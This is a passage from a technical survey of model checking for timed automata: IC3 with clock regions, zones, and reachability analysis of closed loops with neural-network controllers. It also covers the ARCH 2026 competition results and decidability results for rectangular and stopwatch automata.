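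3. To deal with an obligation (s, i), check whether s has a predecessor in Fᵢ₋₁ other than s itself. If it has none, add a clause to Fᵢ that excludes s, and add the same clause to all earlier frames. If it has a predecessor z, deal with (z, i − 1) first and then return to s.
4. If an obligation reaches F₀, the chain of predecessors is a run from an initial state to a bad one, and the property is false.

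When Fᵢ = Fᵢ₊₁, every successor of a state in Fᵢ is in Fᵢ. Fᵢ also contains the initial states and no bad states, so it is an inductive invariant.

IC3 generalises the clause "not s" before adding it in step 3, since removing one state at a time would be hopeless on a machine with 2¹³⁰ states. It drops literals one by one, as long as the shorter clause still holds initially and after one step from Fᵢ₋₁. A clause with fewer literals is harder to satisfy, so it excludes more states.

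Each of these checks involves a single step of the system, whereas k-induction gives the solver a formula with k copies of the transition relation. Bradley remarks that the k a proof needs is sometimes small but can be prohibitively large. IC3 makes many more solver calls, each much smaller.

### From one state to its clock region

With real-valued clocks, removing one state at a time fails. If IC3 excludes c = 1.4, the solver can return c = 1.41 next. Kindermann and colleagues solve this by replacing each state the solver returns with the whole region containing it before IC3 uses it.

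Their example is a timer in a safety system. When a signal x₁ comes on, the timer resets clock d and switches on an output x₂, which stays on for 2 seconds. A second clock c belongs to another part of the system. The largest constants are 3 for c and 2 for d. Suppose the solver returns a state in which x₁ is off, x₂ is on, c = 1.4 and d = 1.65, so the output has 0.35 s left. Lifting turns each of these facts into conditions that hold throughout the region, and the blocking clause contains the opposite of each condition:

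| Fact about the state | Conditions on the region | Literals in the blocking clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ is off | ¬x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ is on | x₂ | ¬x₂ |
| c = 1.4 | c > 1, c < 2 | c ≤ 1, c ≥ 2 |
| d = 1.65 | d > 1, d < 2 | d ≤ 1, d ≥ 2 |
| 0.4 < 0.65 | d > c | d ≤ c |

The last row expresses the order of the fractional parts. In general, if c has the smaller fractional part, the condition is

d > c − ⌊c⌋ + ⌊d⌋

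where ⌊c⌋ and ⌊d⌋ are the integer parts in the state that the solver returned. Here both are 1 and cancel. For c = 2.4 and d = 1.7 the condition would be d > c − 1. A clock above its cut-off contributes only the condition that it is above it. A clock at a whole number, say c = 2, contributes c ≤ 2 and c ≥ 2 as separate conditions, so that generalisation can drop one and keep the other.

Because the integer parts are known numbers, the formula doesn't need fractional parts, and the clocks don't need to be split as in k-induction. Every condition on clocks bounds either a single clock or the difference of two. Such conditions belong to difference logic, a fragment of arithmetic that has fast decision procedures.

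The watchdog's stalling property is a small example of the whole procedure. The initial frame F₀ consists of the states in Working with c = d, and none of them has a bad successor. IC3 adds F₁, which contains all good states. The solver can then return the state in Working with c = 1.5 and d = 2, which leads to a bad state. Lifting this state gives the region with d = 2 and c between 1 and 2. No state in F₀ can step into this region, so IC3 may exclude it from F₁.

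The full clause has the literals c ≤ 1, c ≥ 2, d < 2 and d > 2, one for the location and one for the order of the fractional parts. Generalisation can reduce it to

c ≥ 2 or d < 2

which excludes eight of the 60 clock regions in every location. With this clause in place, no state in F₁ has a bad successor. IC3 adds F₂, the clause carries over to it, and F₁ = F₂. The proof is finished after the solver has produced a single troublesome state, and most of the 60 regions have never come up.

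### What clock regions contribute to the proof

Kindermann and colleagues base the correctness of their method on every clause respecting regions, meaning that a clause is true for all states of a region or for none. Clauses still respect regions after generalisation drops literals, because each literal does so on its own. A frame therefore contains either all of a region or none of it. When IC3 checks for predecessors, it searches for a step from the earlier frame into any state of the region, and if there is none, it can correctly exclude the whole region.

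If there is such a step, the solver returns a state z with a successor in the region of s. Region equivalence is a bisimulation, meaning that equivalent states can match each other's steps, so every state in the region of z has a successor in the region of s. A chain of obligations that reaches an initial state therefore corresponds to a real run, even though the individual states the solver returned may not form a run themselves.

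IC3 terminates because there are finitely many regions. Each new clause removes at least one region from a frame, so no frame can shrink forever. As long as all neighbouring frames differ, each one contains at least one more region than the frame before it, so the sequence can't be longer than the number of regions.

If we lifted states to cells of a finite partition that is not a bisimulation, the search would still end and a proof of safety would still be valid, but a reported violation could be spurious. With a bisimulation that has infinitely many classes, every answer would be correct, but the search might never end.

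Kindermann and colleagues also tried to exclude several regions at a time. If the system can't reach a region, it can't reach any region that leads there by waiting alone, because it could then wait until it got there. For c = 3 and d = 2.7, the clock conditions for all these regions together are just c ≤ 3 and d > c − 1. But for other states, the larger set needs more conditions than a single region. If 24 clocks are all below their cut-offs and have different fractional parts, a single region needs 48 bounds on clocks and 276 comparisons between them, while the larger set needs 24 bounds and 552 comparisons.

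### The diesel generator and Fischer's protocol

The experiments of 2012 began with the diesel generator model. Earlier attempts to verify it had not gone well. The model checker NuSMV had produced partial results on a simplified version with discrete time, and UPPAAL had been even less successful. Kindermann and colleagues wrote both of their methods in Python, used the SMT solver Yices, and allowed each run one hour and 2 GB of memory. For comparison, they encoded the clock regions as Boolean variables and ran Bradley's original IC3 on the result. There were 15 properties, of which 7 hold and 8 are violated:

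| Properties of the full model | Timed IC3 | k-induction | Regions as Boolean variables, then IC3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 that hold | 0.5–0.7 s | about 0.5 s | 2 solved in about 3 minutes, 5 timeouts |
| 4 that are violated | 0.5–0.6 s | 0.6–0.9 s | 4 solved in 1–3 minutes |
| 4 others that are violated | 4 timeouts | 2.1–2.4 s | 1 solved in about 3 minutes, 3 timeouts |

The last column is the most relevant to Premise 2. Its method also uses clock regions, but builds them into the model from the start, and it timed out on 8 of the 15 properties. Lifting states as they come up was hundreds of times faster on most of the properties both methods solved.

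Timed IC3 did badly on four of the violated properties, but on a smaller part of the generator, with 7 clocks and 64 variables, it found the same four violations in about 0.3 s each. Kindermann and colleagues suspect that the cause is the depth-first order of its backward search, which can follow one chain of predecessors for a long time before it tries another. Bounded model checking, which k-induction includes, checks all short runs first. In Bradley's experience with hardware, IC3 is also often slower than bounded model checking at finding bugs, although it can find deep bugs that other formal methods miss.

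Most of these running times were too short to compare properly, so Kindermann and colleagues generated 10,000 random properties for each of the two models, the full one and the smaller one. Each property was a clause of three literals. K-induction did very well on the violated properties, and timed IC3 was significantly faster on those that hold. They therefore conclude that IC3 and bounded model checking should be run in parallel. Excluding several regions at a time made IC3 faster on the smaller model but slower on the full one, probably because of the extra comparisons between 24 clocks. Engineers would not want to prove random clauses, so these results are more useful for comparing the methods than for estimating how often they would succeed in practice.

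The last test was Fischer's protocol, a standard benchmark in which several processes use a shared variable and timed delays to ensure that only one at a time enters a critical section. The protocol has little nondeterminism apart from its timing, so it suits UPPAAL, which searches states one by one. UPPAAL was much faster than timed IC3, though the running times of both grew at a similar rate as processes were added. The method with Boolean variables timed out at five processes, and k-induction at three. De Moura and colleagues had proved an instance of Fischer's protocol by k-induction with k = 4 in 0.71 s, so a quick proof for a small instance did not reliably predict performance on larger ones.

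### From regions to zones

A clock region is often smaller than necessary. In the watchdog, the states in Working from which the next jump can lead to a bad state form the zone d = 2, c < 2, which covers four clock regions. *Timed Automata Verification via IC3 with Zones* (Isenberg and Wehrheim, 2014) therefore modifies IC3 to use zones when it carries a counterexample to induction backwards.

*Incremental Inductive Verification of Parameterized Timed Systems* (Isenberg, 2017) applies this algorithm to systems with any number of identical components. The method verifies the smallest instance and extends IC3's inductive invariant to a candidate for the next larger instance. If the candidate is an invariant there, a theorem guarantees that the property holds for every size. Otherwise the method continues with the larger instance, and it may keep going until the instances become too big to verify.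 A search that only lists reachable zones doesn't directly provide a formula that can be extended in this way.

*Lazy Reachability Checking for Timed Automata using Interpolants* (Tóth and Majzik, 2017) uses blocking in forward search too. Its algorithm stores two zones at every node of the search tree: the exact set of reachable clock values and a larger set, which at first contains all clock values. If the larger set allows a jump that the exact one doesn't, the algorithm propagates the zone that allows this jump backwards, much as IC3 does with an obligation, and shrinks the larger sets just enough to exclude it.

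It finds the right amount by computing an interpolant, a zone that contains the exact set, doesn't overlap the offending zone, and constrains only clocks that both of them constrain. In the watchdog, c ≥ d throughout the exact set after one signal, and the offending zone is d = 2, c < 2. The interpolant is c ≥ d, the reason we gave at the start for why the property holds.

On Fischer's protocol with ten processes, this method took 133 or 150 s, depending on the variant, while an older method based on the constants in guards took 94 s. Both variants and the older method expanded 260,998 nodes, exactly one for each combination of locations and discrete variables, so the clocks no longer increased the size of the search. On another benchmark, this method produced a search tree about 40% smaller but again took somewhat longer.

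### What timed checkers use now

Bouyer and colleagues report the same pattern more generally. In their experience, each control state usually has few zones, and the main bottleneck is the number of control states. They mention a model of robot movements with only three clocks whose larger instances had too many control states to verify.

IC3 remains useful for models with many discrete states. The model checker nuXmv accepts timed automata and verifies them with a form of IC3 that groups states by predicates, such as c < 2, instead of by clock regions. It uses implicit abstraction, in which the solver must find a concrete step that justifies each abstract step, so the tool never has to construct the abstract system in advance. *Exploiting SMT for Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Griggio, 2015) presents this technique as one of several ways to extend IC3 from SAT to SMT solvers. Bouyer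 and colleagues consider nuXmv a powerful alternative for timed models with large discrete state spaces, and they recommend having it available alongside zone-based tools because no single algorithm works for all models.

*Tarzan* (Manini, Rossi and San Pietro, 2026) returns to explicit clock regions and describes a library that searches them forwards and backwards. In a comparison with the zone-based tools UPPAAL and TChecker, zones were better for automata with large constants and strict guards such as x < 5. The region-based search was faster for automata without strict guards and for those with guards that hold at a single instant, such as x = 5. A sampling clock that triggers the controller exactly every 0.1 s has a guard of this kind.

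### Premise 2 and variables that are not clocks

Premise 2 is true for timed automata. Both k-induction and IC3 can use clock regions without listing them, and the diesel generator example shows that this can work on an industrial model. But IC3 missed four violations that k-induction found in seconds, and most timed checkers now use zones or predicates in the search itself.

The success also depends on what the models contain. All 24 of the generator's continuous variables are clocks.

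Suppose we added a car's speed to such a model as a real-valued variable v, and the solver returned a state with v = 29.7 m/s. The lifting rule keeps the exact value of variables that are not clocks, so the blocking clause would exclude only that speed, and the solver could return 29.71 m/s next. Generalisation might find a clause that covers a range of speeds, but it isn't guaranteed to, and the termination argument no longer applies. De Moura and colleagues proved properties of three small models with continuous variables other than clocks, including a water-level monitor and a leaking gas burner, in at most 1.13 s each. Those proofs didn't use clock regions, and the theorem that makes k-induction complete for timed automata doesn't cover such models.

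## How closed loops with neural controllers are verified today

Current tools for neural controllers work directly with speeds, distances and angles and don't use clock regions. They start from the set of permitted initial states and, for each control period in turn, compute a set that contains every state the plant could be in. If none of these sets contains a bad state, the loop is safe up to the last period computed. The exact sets usually have complicated shapes, so the tools enclose them in simpler ones, and the main difficulty is keeping the enclosures tight.

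### Enclosing the network's commands

A verification tool handles each control period in two steps. It first encloses all commands that the network can give for the current set of states. It then encloses the plant's motion under those commands, and the result is the starting set for the next period.

A network with two neurons is enough to show the first step. Suppose a car can set its speed directly, and let x be the difference in metres between the actual and the desired gap to the car ahead. Once a second, the network reads x and commands the rate u at which the gap should change:

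u = max(0, −x/2) − max(0, x/2)

The two terms combine to u = −x/2, so x halves every second. A verifier processes the neurons one at a time and doesn't make this simplification.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. If x lies between −1 and 1, both neurons have inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 and therefore outputs between 0 and 0.5, so u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. This happens to be the exact range of commands.

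Linear bounds contain more information. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how this verifier encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's input p can be anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number h, then

αp ≤ max(0, p) ≤ h(p − l)/(h − l)

where the tool may choose any α from 0 to 1. A neuron that is on or off for the whole range needs no approximation. In the example, α = 1/2 puts each neuron's output between p/2 and p/2 + 1/4, and substituting these bounds into the formula for u gives

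−x/2 − 1/4 ≤ u ≤ −x/2 + 1/4

For deeper networks, the verifier starts with the output and substitutes such bounds layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. This takes about as long as computing a gradient.

Zonotopes express the same information with symbols. A zonotope is the set of all values of an expression such as

u = −e₁/2 + e₂/8 − e₃/8

where each symbol eᵢ can be any number from −1 to 1. Here e₁ is the unknown x, and the other two symbols stand for the approximation errors at the two neurons. Because x and u share the symbol e₁, the tool retains the fact that a larger x means a smaller u.

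### Enclosing the plant's motion

The toy plant needs no further work because x becomes x + u after one second. A real plant follows differential equations, and the tool has to enclose its motion throughout the period as well as at the end. This enclosure, called a flowpipe, is usually built from Taylor models, each of which is a polynomial plus an interval guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error.

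For example, without air drag, the cruise-control car's acceleration a obeys a′ = 2(a_c − a), where a_c is the command. Suppose a starts at 0 and the network's command lies between −3 and −1 m/s². Since the command stays constant for 0.1 s, the tool can treat it as another plant variable whose rate of change is zero.

A first approximation comes from inserting a = 0 into the right-hand side and integrating, which gives a ≈ 2a_c·t. To bound the error r, the tool guesses an interval, say −0.1 to 0.1, and inserts 2a_c·t + r into the right-hand side. Integrating again gives

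2a_c·t − 2a_c·t² − (twice the integral of r)

For t up to 0.1 s, the second term lies between 0 and 0.06 and the third between −0.02 and 0.02. The new error therefore lies between −0.02 and 0.08, which is inside the guessed interval and proves that the guess was correct. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes the general procedure, called Picard iteration. If the new interval isn't inside the old one, the tool tries a larger guess; otherwise, it can repeat the calculation to tighten the bound.

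At the end of the period, the acceleration is 0.2a_c plus an error between −0.02 and 0.08. This formula still contains the command a_c, so the tool can account for stronger braking commands producing stronger braking. The error grows roughly with the square of the time step, so tools usually divide a control period into several shorter steps.

### How errors compound

In the two-neuron example, interval arithmetic found the exact range of the command u, but it overestimates the range of x + u in the next step. It keeps only the separate bounds on x (−1 to 1) and u (−0.5 to 0.5), so it must allow for x = 1 together with u = 0.5, although the network never outputs that command when x = 1. The resulting enclosure for x + u runs from −1.5 to 1.5, which is three times as wide as the true range.

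With linear bounds, the next value lies between x/2 − 1/4 and x/2 + 1/4, so the enclosure runs from −0.75 to 0.75. These bounds are worse than intervals for the network on its own, since they allow commands up to 0.75. They are still better for the closed loop because they preserve the link between x and u. The difference grows quickly over several periods:

| Largest possible deviation from the desired gap (m) | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 5 s | After 10 s |
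| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True value | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Linear bounds | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Intervals | 1.5 | 2.25 | 7.6 | 58 |

With intervals, a controller that works perfectly appears to lose control of the car.

Real tools can lose the link when one component passes its result to the next. According to Shen and Chou, earlier tools that combine Taylor models with linear bounds typically turn the Taylor model into intervals before they analyse the network. Their tool, DiffReach, keeps the linear terms throughout. They compared it with the interval-based tool immrax on a model of a quadrotor drone. Immrax was slightly faster, but its enclosures became infinitely large in up to 95% of cases.

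Boxes also lose the links between plant variables. If the plant's motion turns a square of states by 45 degrees in each period, the smallest upright square around the turned one has sides √2 times as long. After eight periods, the true set has returned to its starting position, but the sides of the enclosure are 16 times as long. A zonotope avoids this growth because it can turn with the set.

The standard remedy for loose enclosures is to split the initial set and analyse each piece separately. With intervals, this helps only a little in the two-neuron example. Every piece still becomes 1.5 times as wide each second, so keeping the deviation below 1 m for ten seconds takes 58 pieces. A plant with six variables, each split into 58, would need 38 billion pieces. Linear bounds need only one cut, at x = 0. Each neuron is then always on or always off in each half, so the bounds become exact.

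Where to split therefore matters a great deal. Li and colleagues recommend splitting the variable whose range, multiplied by the bound's slope, is largest. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) keeps the same symbols throughout the loop and uses them to decide how to split the initial set.

Splitting adds little running time when a graphics processor can handle many pieces at once. In one of Shen and Chou's tests, eight pieces reduced the volume of the enclosure by 70%, while the running time rose from 2.1 to 4.8 ms. The gain was much smaller for a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, where 512 pieces reduced the width of the enclosure for the arm's tip, in one direction, from 0.84 to 0.74. Sampled trajectories covered a width of 0.48, so much of the remaining width may be approximation error.

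### The 2026 competition

The ARCH competition on neural controllers, the source of the cruise-control benchmark, shows what these methods can do in practice. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on 12 benchmarks, all on the same 64-core server:

- CORA represents sets by polynomial zonotopes, which can also contain products of symbols and so describe curved sets.
- CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant.
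- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant.
- Immrax uses intervals and polytopes, and treats the network as if it reacted continuously instead of at sampling instants.

Immrax has results for only six problems, including cruise control in 0.12 s. The other three tools produced these results on some of the most informative benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Plant variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
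| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | undecided |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s | undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | 0.4 s | violated (5.6 s) | violated (1.2 s) | violated (0.4 s) |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | undecided |
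| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | undecided | no result | undecided |

All of the tools verify cruise control easily, but the quadrotor is much harder. Its position and velocity can start anywhere within 0.4 of zero in each direction, and a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons has to bring it to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 s. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 subsets and took almost an hour, about a hundred times as long as CORA. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower in each of the six variables.

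However, CORA couldn't decide the double pendulum, in which a network controls two linked rods through torques at the joints. CROWN-Reach verified it with 225 subsets and JuliaReach with 72. The controller labelled "more robust" had to meet a different requirement with tighter limits, and failed. Proving a violation is easier than proving safety because one violating trajectory is enough. CORA, for example, first simulates random runs and, if one breaks the requirement, computes a rigorous enclosure of that run.

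In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The two controllers have the same architecture, but one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified that controller about 180 times as fast as the other. So the difficulty of a proof depends on how the network was trained, as well as on the size of the network and the plant.

### Aircraft advisories and spacecraft docking

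VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, has more discrete structure than the other benchmarks. Once a second it gives the pilot one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb". It consists of nine ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network receives the relative altitude of the two aircraft, the climb rate of the pilot's own aircraft, and the time until the two are no longer horizontally separated. The network returns nine scores, and the highest-scoring advisory becomes the new one. The remaining time counts down at rate 1, much like a clock in a timed automaton, but the altitude and the climb rate do not behave like clocks.

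At the start, the system's own aircraft is descending towards another aircraft about 130 feet below. Their altitudes must differ by more than 100 feet after each of the next ten seconds, however the pilot follows the advisories. Most advisories let the pilot choose among three accelerations, so there are up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences.

The tools checked only the sequences in which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration and those in which the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together. With the middle choice, the system was safe for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and unsafe for 25.5 and 28.5. With the other choice, it was safe only for 19.5. Each check took less than half a second. The results don't prove the original property even for the slowest descent, because bringing the aircraft closer now may trigger a stronger advisory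 later, and so may not be the most dangerous choice.

CROWN-Reach also checks at every step that the whole enclosure leads to the same advisory. If the enclosure led to more than one, the analysis would have to branch and follow each possible advisory separately.

Nobody solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, although it has only four plant variables and linear dynamics. A network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons steers a small spacecraft towards another one, and the permitted speed decreases as they get closer:

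speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement. The margins are also very small. At the closest permitted starting point, 99 m away, the speed limit is 0.403 m/s and the highest permitted starting speed is 0.396 m/s, so an enclosure that overstates the speed by 2% already contains a violation. CORA's enclosures grew enormously over the 40 s, although simulated runs remained stable. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of starting velocities, which made the margin much larger.

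As Sasaki and colleagues point out, the networks in the competition are fairly simple. They have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, while verifiers for isolated networks can handle some larger ones. Progress from 2025 to 2026 was mostly in speed, and the list of solved problems hardly changed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 to 14 minutes.

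### Branch-and-bound on the whole loop

In branch-and-bound, the verifier computes bounds for each piece, discards the pieces where the bounds prove the property, and splits the rest again. This works well for isolated networks. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, extends it with an algorithm called CLIPPER, which treats the network and the plant together.

CLIPPER chains one copy of the network and the plant per control step into one large formula for the whole run. It can then compute linear bounds across several steps while preserving how later states depend on earlier ones. If the bounds are too loose, it can split a neuron into its on and off cases, or split the range of a plant variable at any time step. With the same number of pieces, splitting at intermediate steps gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial set, and took 15 to 25% longer.

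Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 competition. It solved ten, and the quadrotor and docking problems remained undecided. CORA came next with eight. Two older solvers translate the loop into mixed-integer linear programs, which combine linear constraints with yes-or-no variables for the neurons. They supported only four of the problems, and CLIPPER was between 3.5 and 1,000 times as fast on those. On the unicycle, a simple car model, CLIPPER took 79 s and the older solvers took 3,941 and 16,348 s, but CORA took 13 s.

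These results are for a simplified version of the plants, in which the state jumps once per control step by its current rate of change times the step length, instead of following the differential equations. A proof for this version doesn't cover what happens between steps. Results for one version also don't reliably carry over to the other. CROWN-Reach failed on the simplified cruise-control problem and CORA failed on the simplified quadrotor, although both tools solved the continuous versions in the 2026 competition.

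Tighter bounds can also reduce splitting. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) computes bounds from a network's curvature as well as its slope, which substantially reduced the number of pieces in tests on linear plants with neural controllers.

### Working backwards from the bad states

Shortening the forward computation also limits the growth of errors. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute most steps forwards from the initial states and the last few backwards from the bad states. The system is safe if no forward set contains a bad state and the last forward set doesn't overlap any of the backward sets. IC3 searches backwards in a similar way.

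Working backwards through a network is difficult because many inputs can produce similar commands. FABRIC starts with a large box of states and uses over-approximations of the network and the plant to compute the smallest box around those that might lead to a bad state in one step. The over-approximations are tighter on this smaller box, so FABRIC repeats the calculation there until the box stops shrinking. On a model of a rotating rigid body, repeating the calculation made the final box about 200 times smaller.

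To prove that the system reaches a goal, FABRIC looks for a different backward set, a box of states that are all guaranteed to reach the goal. It then checks that the last forward set lies inside this box. An over-approximation would not work here, since it could contain states that miss the goal.

The unicycle benchmark has 50 steps, of which FABRIC computed 47 forwards and 3 backwards. With the largest network, forward analysis alone took 2,928 s and proved both that the car reaches its goal and that it avoids the bad states. FABRIC needed separate runs of 385 and 409 s to prove these two properties, so it was 3.7 times as fast in total. With the smaller networks, it was a little over twice as fast. If the first 47 steps took about as long in both methods, the last three must have taken more than three quarters of the time in the forward analysis.

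Whether FABRIC is faster than forward analysis depends on the plant. On a simple benchmark with a cart on a spring, forward analysis took 2 to 3 s and FABRIC took several times as long. For the rotating body, FABRIC was about 1.7 times as fast at proving that the system avoids bad states, but slower at proving that it reaches its goal.

### Safety beyond the last step

None of these improvements removes the limit on the time horizon. The competition's requirements cover between 0.4 and 40 s, and all but one of its benchmarks have at most 50 control steps. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug delivery, calls this limit fundamental to tools that propagate sets. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) adds that these tools' performance degrades rapidly as the horizon grows.

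Shen and Chou measured this effect on a quadrotor with a neural controller. When they extended the horizon to five times its original length, 42% of their test cases ended with infinitely large enclosures. Splitting the initial sets reduced this to 24%.

The two-neuron example shows how an enclosure that fits inside an earlier one can prove safety for all time. With linear bounds, every x between −1 and 1 leads to a value between −0.75 and 0.75 one second later. This single step proves that sampled values starting between −1 and 1 never leave that interval, which makes it an inductive invariant. Interval arithmetic produces a larger set after every step, so it never yields this proof.

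The requirement for the cruise-control benchmark would also have to change. The lead car brakes at about 2 m/s² from 32 m/s, so in the model it would start to move backwards after about 16 s. A useful guarantee for a whole trip would have to cover every sequence of accelerations that a real lead car could produce. The computation would also have to use the distance between the cars instead of their two positions, because the positions keep increasing, so later enclosures would never fit inside earlier ones.

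Teuber and colleagues' proof for their cruise-control car covers unlimited time, but someone has to supply the invariant it depends on. For timed automata, IC3 finds the invariant automatically and is certain to finish. A method that did the same for a neural controller and its plant would be new and useful.

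## Which continuous dynamics still have finitely many classes

In its exact form, Premise 3 requires the loop of network, plant and timing to be a timed automaton. A car doesn't qualify, because its speed and position don't advance at rate 1. But a rule weaker than rate 1 might admit more plants and still leave finitely many classes. To look for such a rule, we can replace the network with a simple switch that picks each command from a short list.

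### Hybrid and rectangular automata

A hybrid automaton is a finite-state machine with real-valued variables. Each location can give the variables any law of motion, usually a differential equation, and jumps between locations can test and change them. In one of Henzinger's examples, a thermostat, the temperature x obeys x′ = −0.1x while the heater is off and x′ = 5 − 0.1x while it is on. The heater may switch on once the temperature is below 19 degrees, and must do so by 18.

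A timed automaton is a hybrid automaton in which every law is x′ = 1. Rectangular automata are more general than timed automata but much simpler than the thermostat. Each location gives every variable an interval of permitted rates, and the variable's rate can vary freely within that interval. For example, the water level in a tank might fall at 2 to 4 cm/s with a valve open and rise at 1 to 3 cm/s with it closed. Guards compare single variables with constants. A jump either keeps a variable's value or resets it to any value in a fixed interval.

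A rectangular automaton is initialised if every jump that changes a variable's interval of rates also gives that variable a new value, independent of the old one. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) showed in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* how to translate an initialised rectangular automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks while preserving reachability. Reachability is therefore in PSPACE, as it is for timed automata.

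### From n variables to 2n + 1 clocks

Henzinger's train example illustrates the translation. The train may slow down when it is 1,000 m from the crossing, and from then on its speed can be anything between 30 and 50 m/s.

The first step replaces the distance x with two variables, its lowest and highest possible values. After t seconds these are 1000 − 50t and 1000 − 30t. The train can be at the crossing when the lower bound is at most zero and the upper bound is at least zero, which holds from 20 s to 33.3 s. If the automaton then takes an edge with the guard x = 0, it sets both bounds to zero. In general, a jump that keeps a variable's value narrows the bounds to exclude values the guard doesn't allow.

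Both new variables have constant rates, so the second step is to rescale them. Dividing the lower bound by −50 gives a variable that starts at −20 and rises at rate 1. This is an ordinary clock except for its starting value, which shifting the constants corrects. Rescaling also fixes the earlier example, where c ran twice as fast as d and the order of their fractional parts could no longer be used to predict anything. The variable c/2 runs at rate 1, and using a finer time unit makes its constants whole numbers again.

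A variable with rate 0 can't be rescaled to rate 1. But in an initialised automaton, a variable gets a new value when it stops, and after the first step that value is one of the finitely many constants in the model. The timed automaton can therefore store the value as part of the location.

The one additional clock handles intervals that are unbounded or exclude their endpoints by detecting whether time has passed since the last jump. For example, if a train's speed must be strictly below 50 m/s, the train can be exactly 1,000 m away at the start, but the lower bound on its distance becomes strict as soon as any time has passed.

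The new automaton has exponentially more locations than the old one, but the problem stays in PSPACE for the same reason as with the region graph.

The translation preserves reachability but isn't a bisimulation, because one state of the timed automaton stands for an interval of train positions, and positions in the same interval can have different futures. Henzinger reports that in some rectangular automata with only two variables, no two states are bisimilar, so each state is its own class. Henzinger and Majumdar note that an algorithm that keeps splitting classes until they form a bisimulation therefore never stops on some rectangular automata. There are still finitely many classes if we only require equivalent states to allow the same sequences of events. For Premise 2, region-based IC3 should therefore run on the translated automaton, where its termination proof applies, rather than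 on the original one.

Initialised rectangular automata can model practical timing problems such as drift in hardware clocks. A clock that drifts by up to one part in ten thousand is a variable with a rate between 0.9999 and 1.0001. This interval never changes, so the variable satisfies the initialisation rule. Ho and Wong-Toi used HyTech, a model checker that searches hybrid automata directly, to verify a protocol used in Philips audio equipment with drifting clocks.

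Henzinger and colleagues showed that HyTech's search terminates on every initialised rectangular automaton without the doubled set of variables, if the model is changed slightly. The change adds edges that let a variable above the largest relevant constant jump to any other value above it, and a variable below the smallest jump to any other value below it. Like the cut-off in clock regions, this removes distinctions that don't affect any guard.

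### The initialisation rule

The gate at the railway crossing closes and opens at 9 degrees per second. If the controller can reverse it partway through closing, say at 40 degrees, the rate changes from −9 to 9 while the angle stays at 40, which breaks the initialisation rule.

If the gate always completes its movement before reversing, it reverses only at 0 or 90 degrees. The model can then assign 90 to a variable that already equals 90, which satisfies the rule without changing anything. So the gate doesn't have to jump to satisfy the rule, but the angle at which it reverses can't depend on how long it has been moving.

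Henzinger and colleagues proved that reachability becomes undecidable when a timed automaton has a single stopwatch, because the automaton can then run arbitrary programs. A stopwatch is a variable that runs at rate 1 in some locations and keeps its value in others. Reachability is also undecidable if the stopwatch is replaced by a variable that switches between any other two rates.

Like the earlier proof about the assignment x := x − 1, this proof uses two-counter machines, whose only memory is two non-negative whole numbers. Their instructions add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or jump to another line depending on whether it is zero. Mitra's *Reachability analysis* gives a seven-line program that multiplies 2 by 3. It sets one counter to 2, then repeatedly adds 3 to the other and subtracts 1 from the first until the first is zero. If stopwatch automata can simulate every such program,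 reaching a certain location exactly when the program halts, then reachability is undecidable for them because halting is undecidable for two-counter machines.

Bounded clocks can store arbitrarily large counters. Mukund (1999), in *Automata-theoretic analysis of hybrid systems*, stores a counter value n as the clock value 1/2ⁿ, so subtracting 1 from the counter means doubling the clock value, and adding 1 means halving it.

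Suppose the automaton works in rounds of 2 time units, which another clock measures, and resets clock c whenever it reaches 2. A value of 1/8 at the start of a round is then 1/8 again at the end, because c reaches 2 after 1⅞ units and runs for another 1/8. To subtract 1 from n = 3, the automaton has to turn 1/8 into 1/4. With a stopwatch z, it can do this in three rounds:

| Round | What the automaton does | c at the end | z at the end |
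| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Resets z when c reaches 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | Stops z at the start and restarts it when c reaches 2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 3 | Resets both c and z when z reaches 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The first round copies c to z. In the second, z stays at 1/8 for 1⅞ time units and then runs for the last 1/8, which doubles its value. The third round copies the result back to c. The doubling depends on z keeping its value while it is stopped. In an initialised automaton, z would have to take a new value when it stopped, so the old one would be lost.

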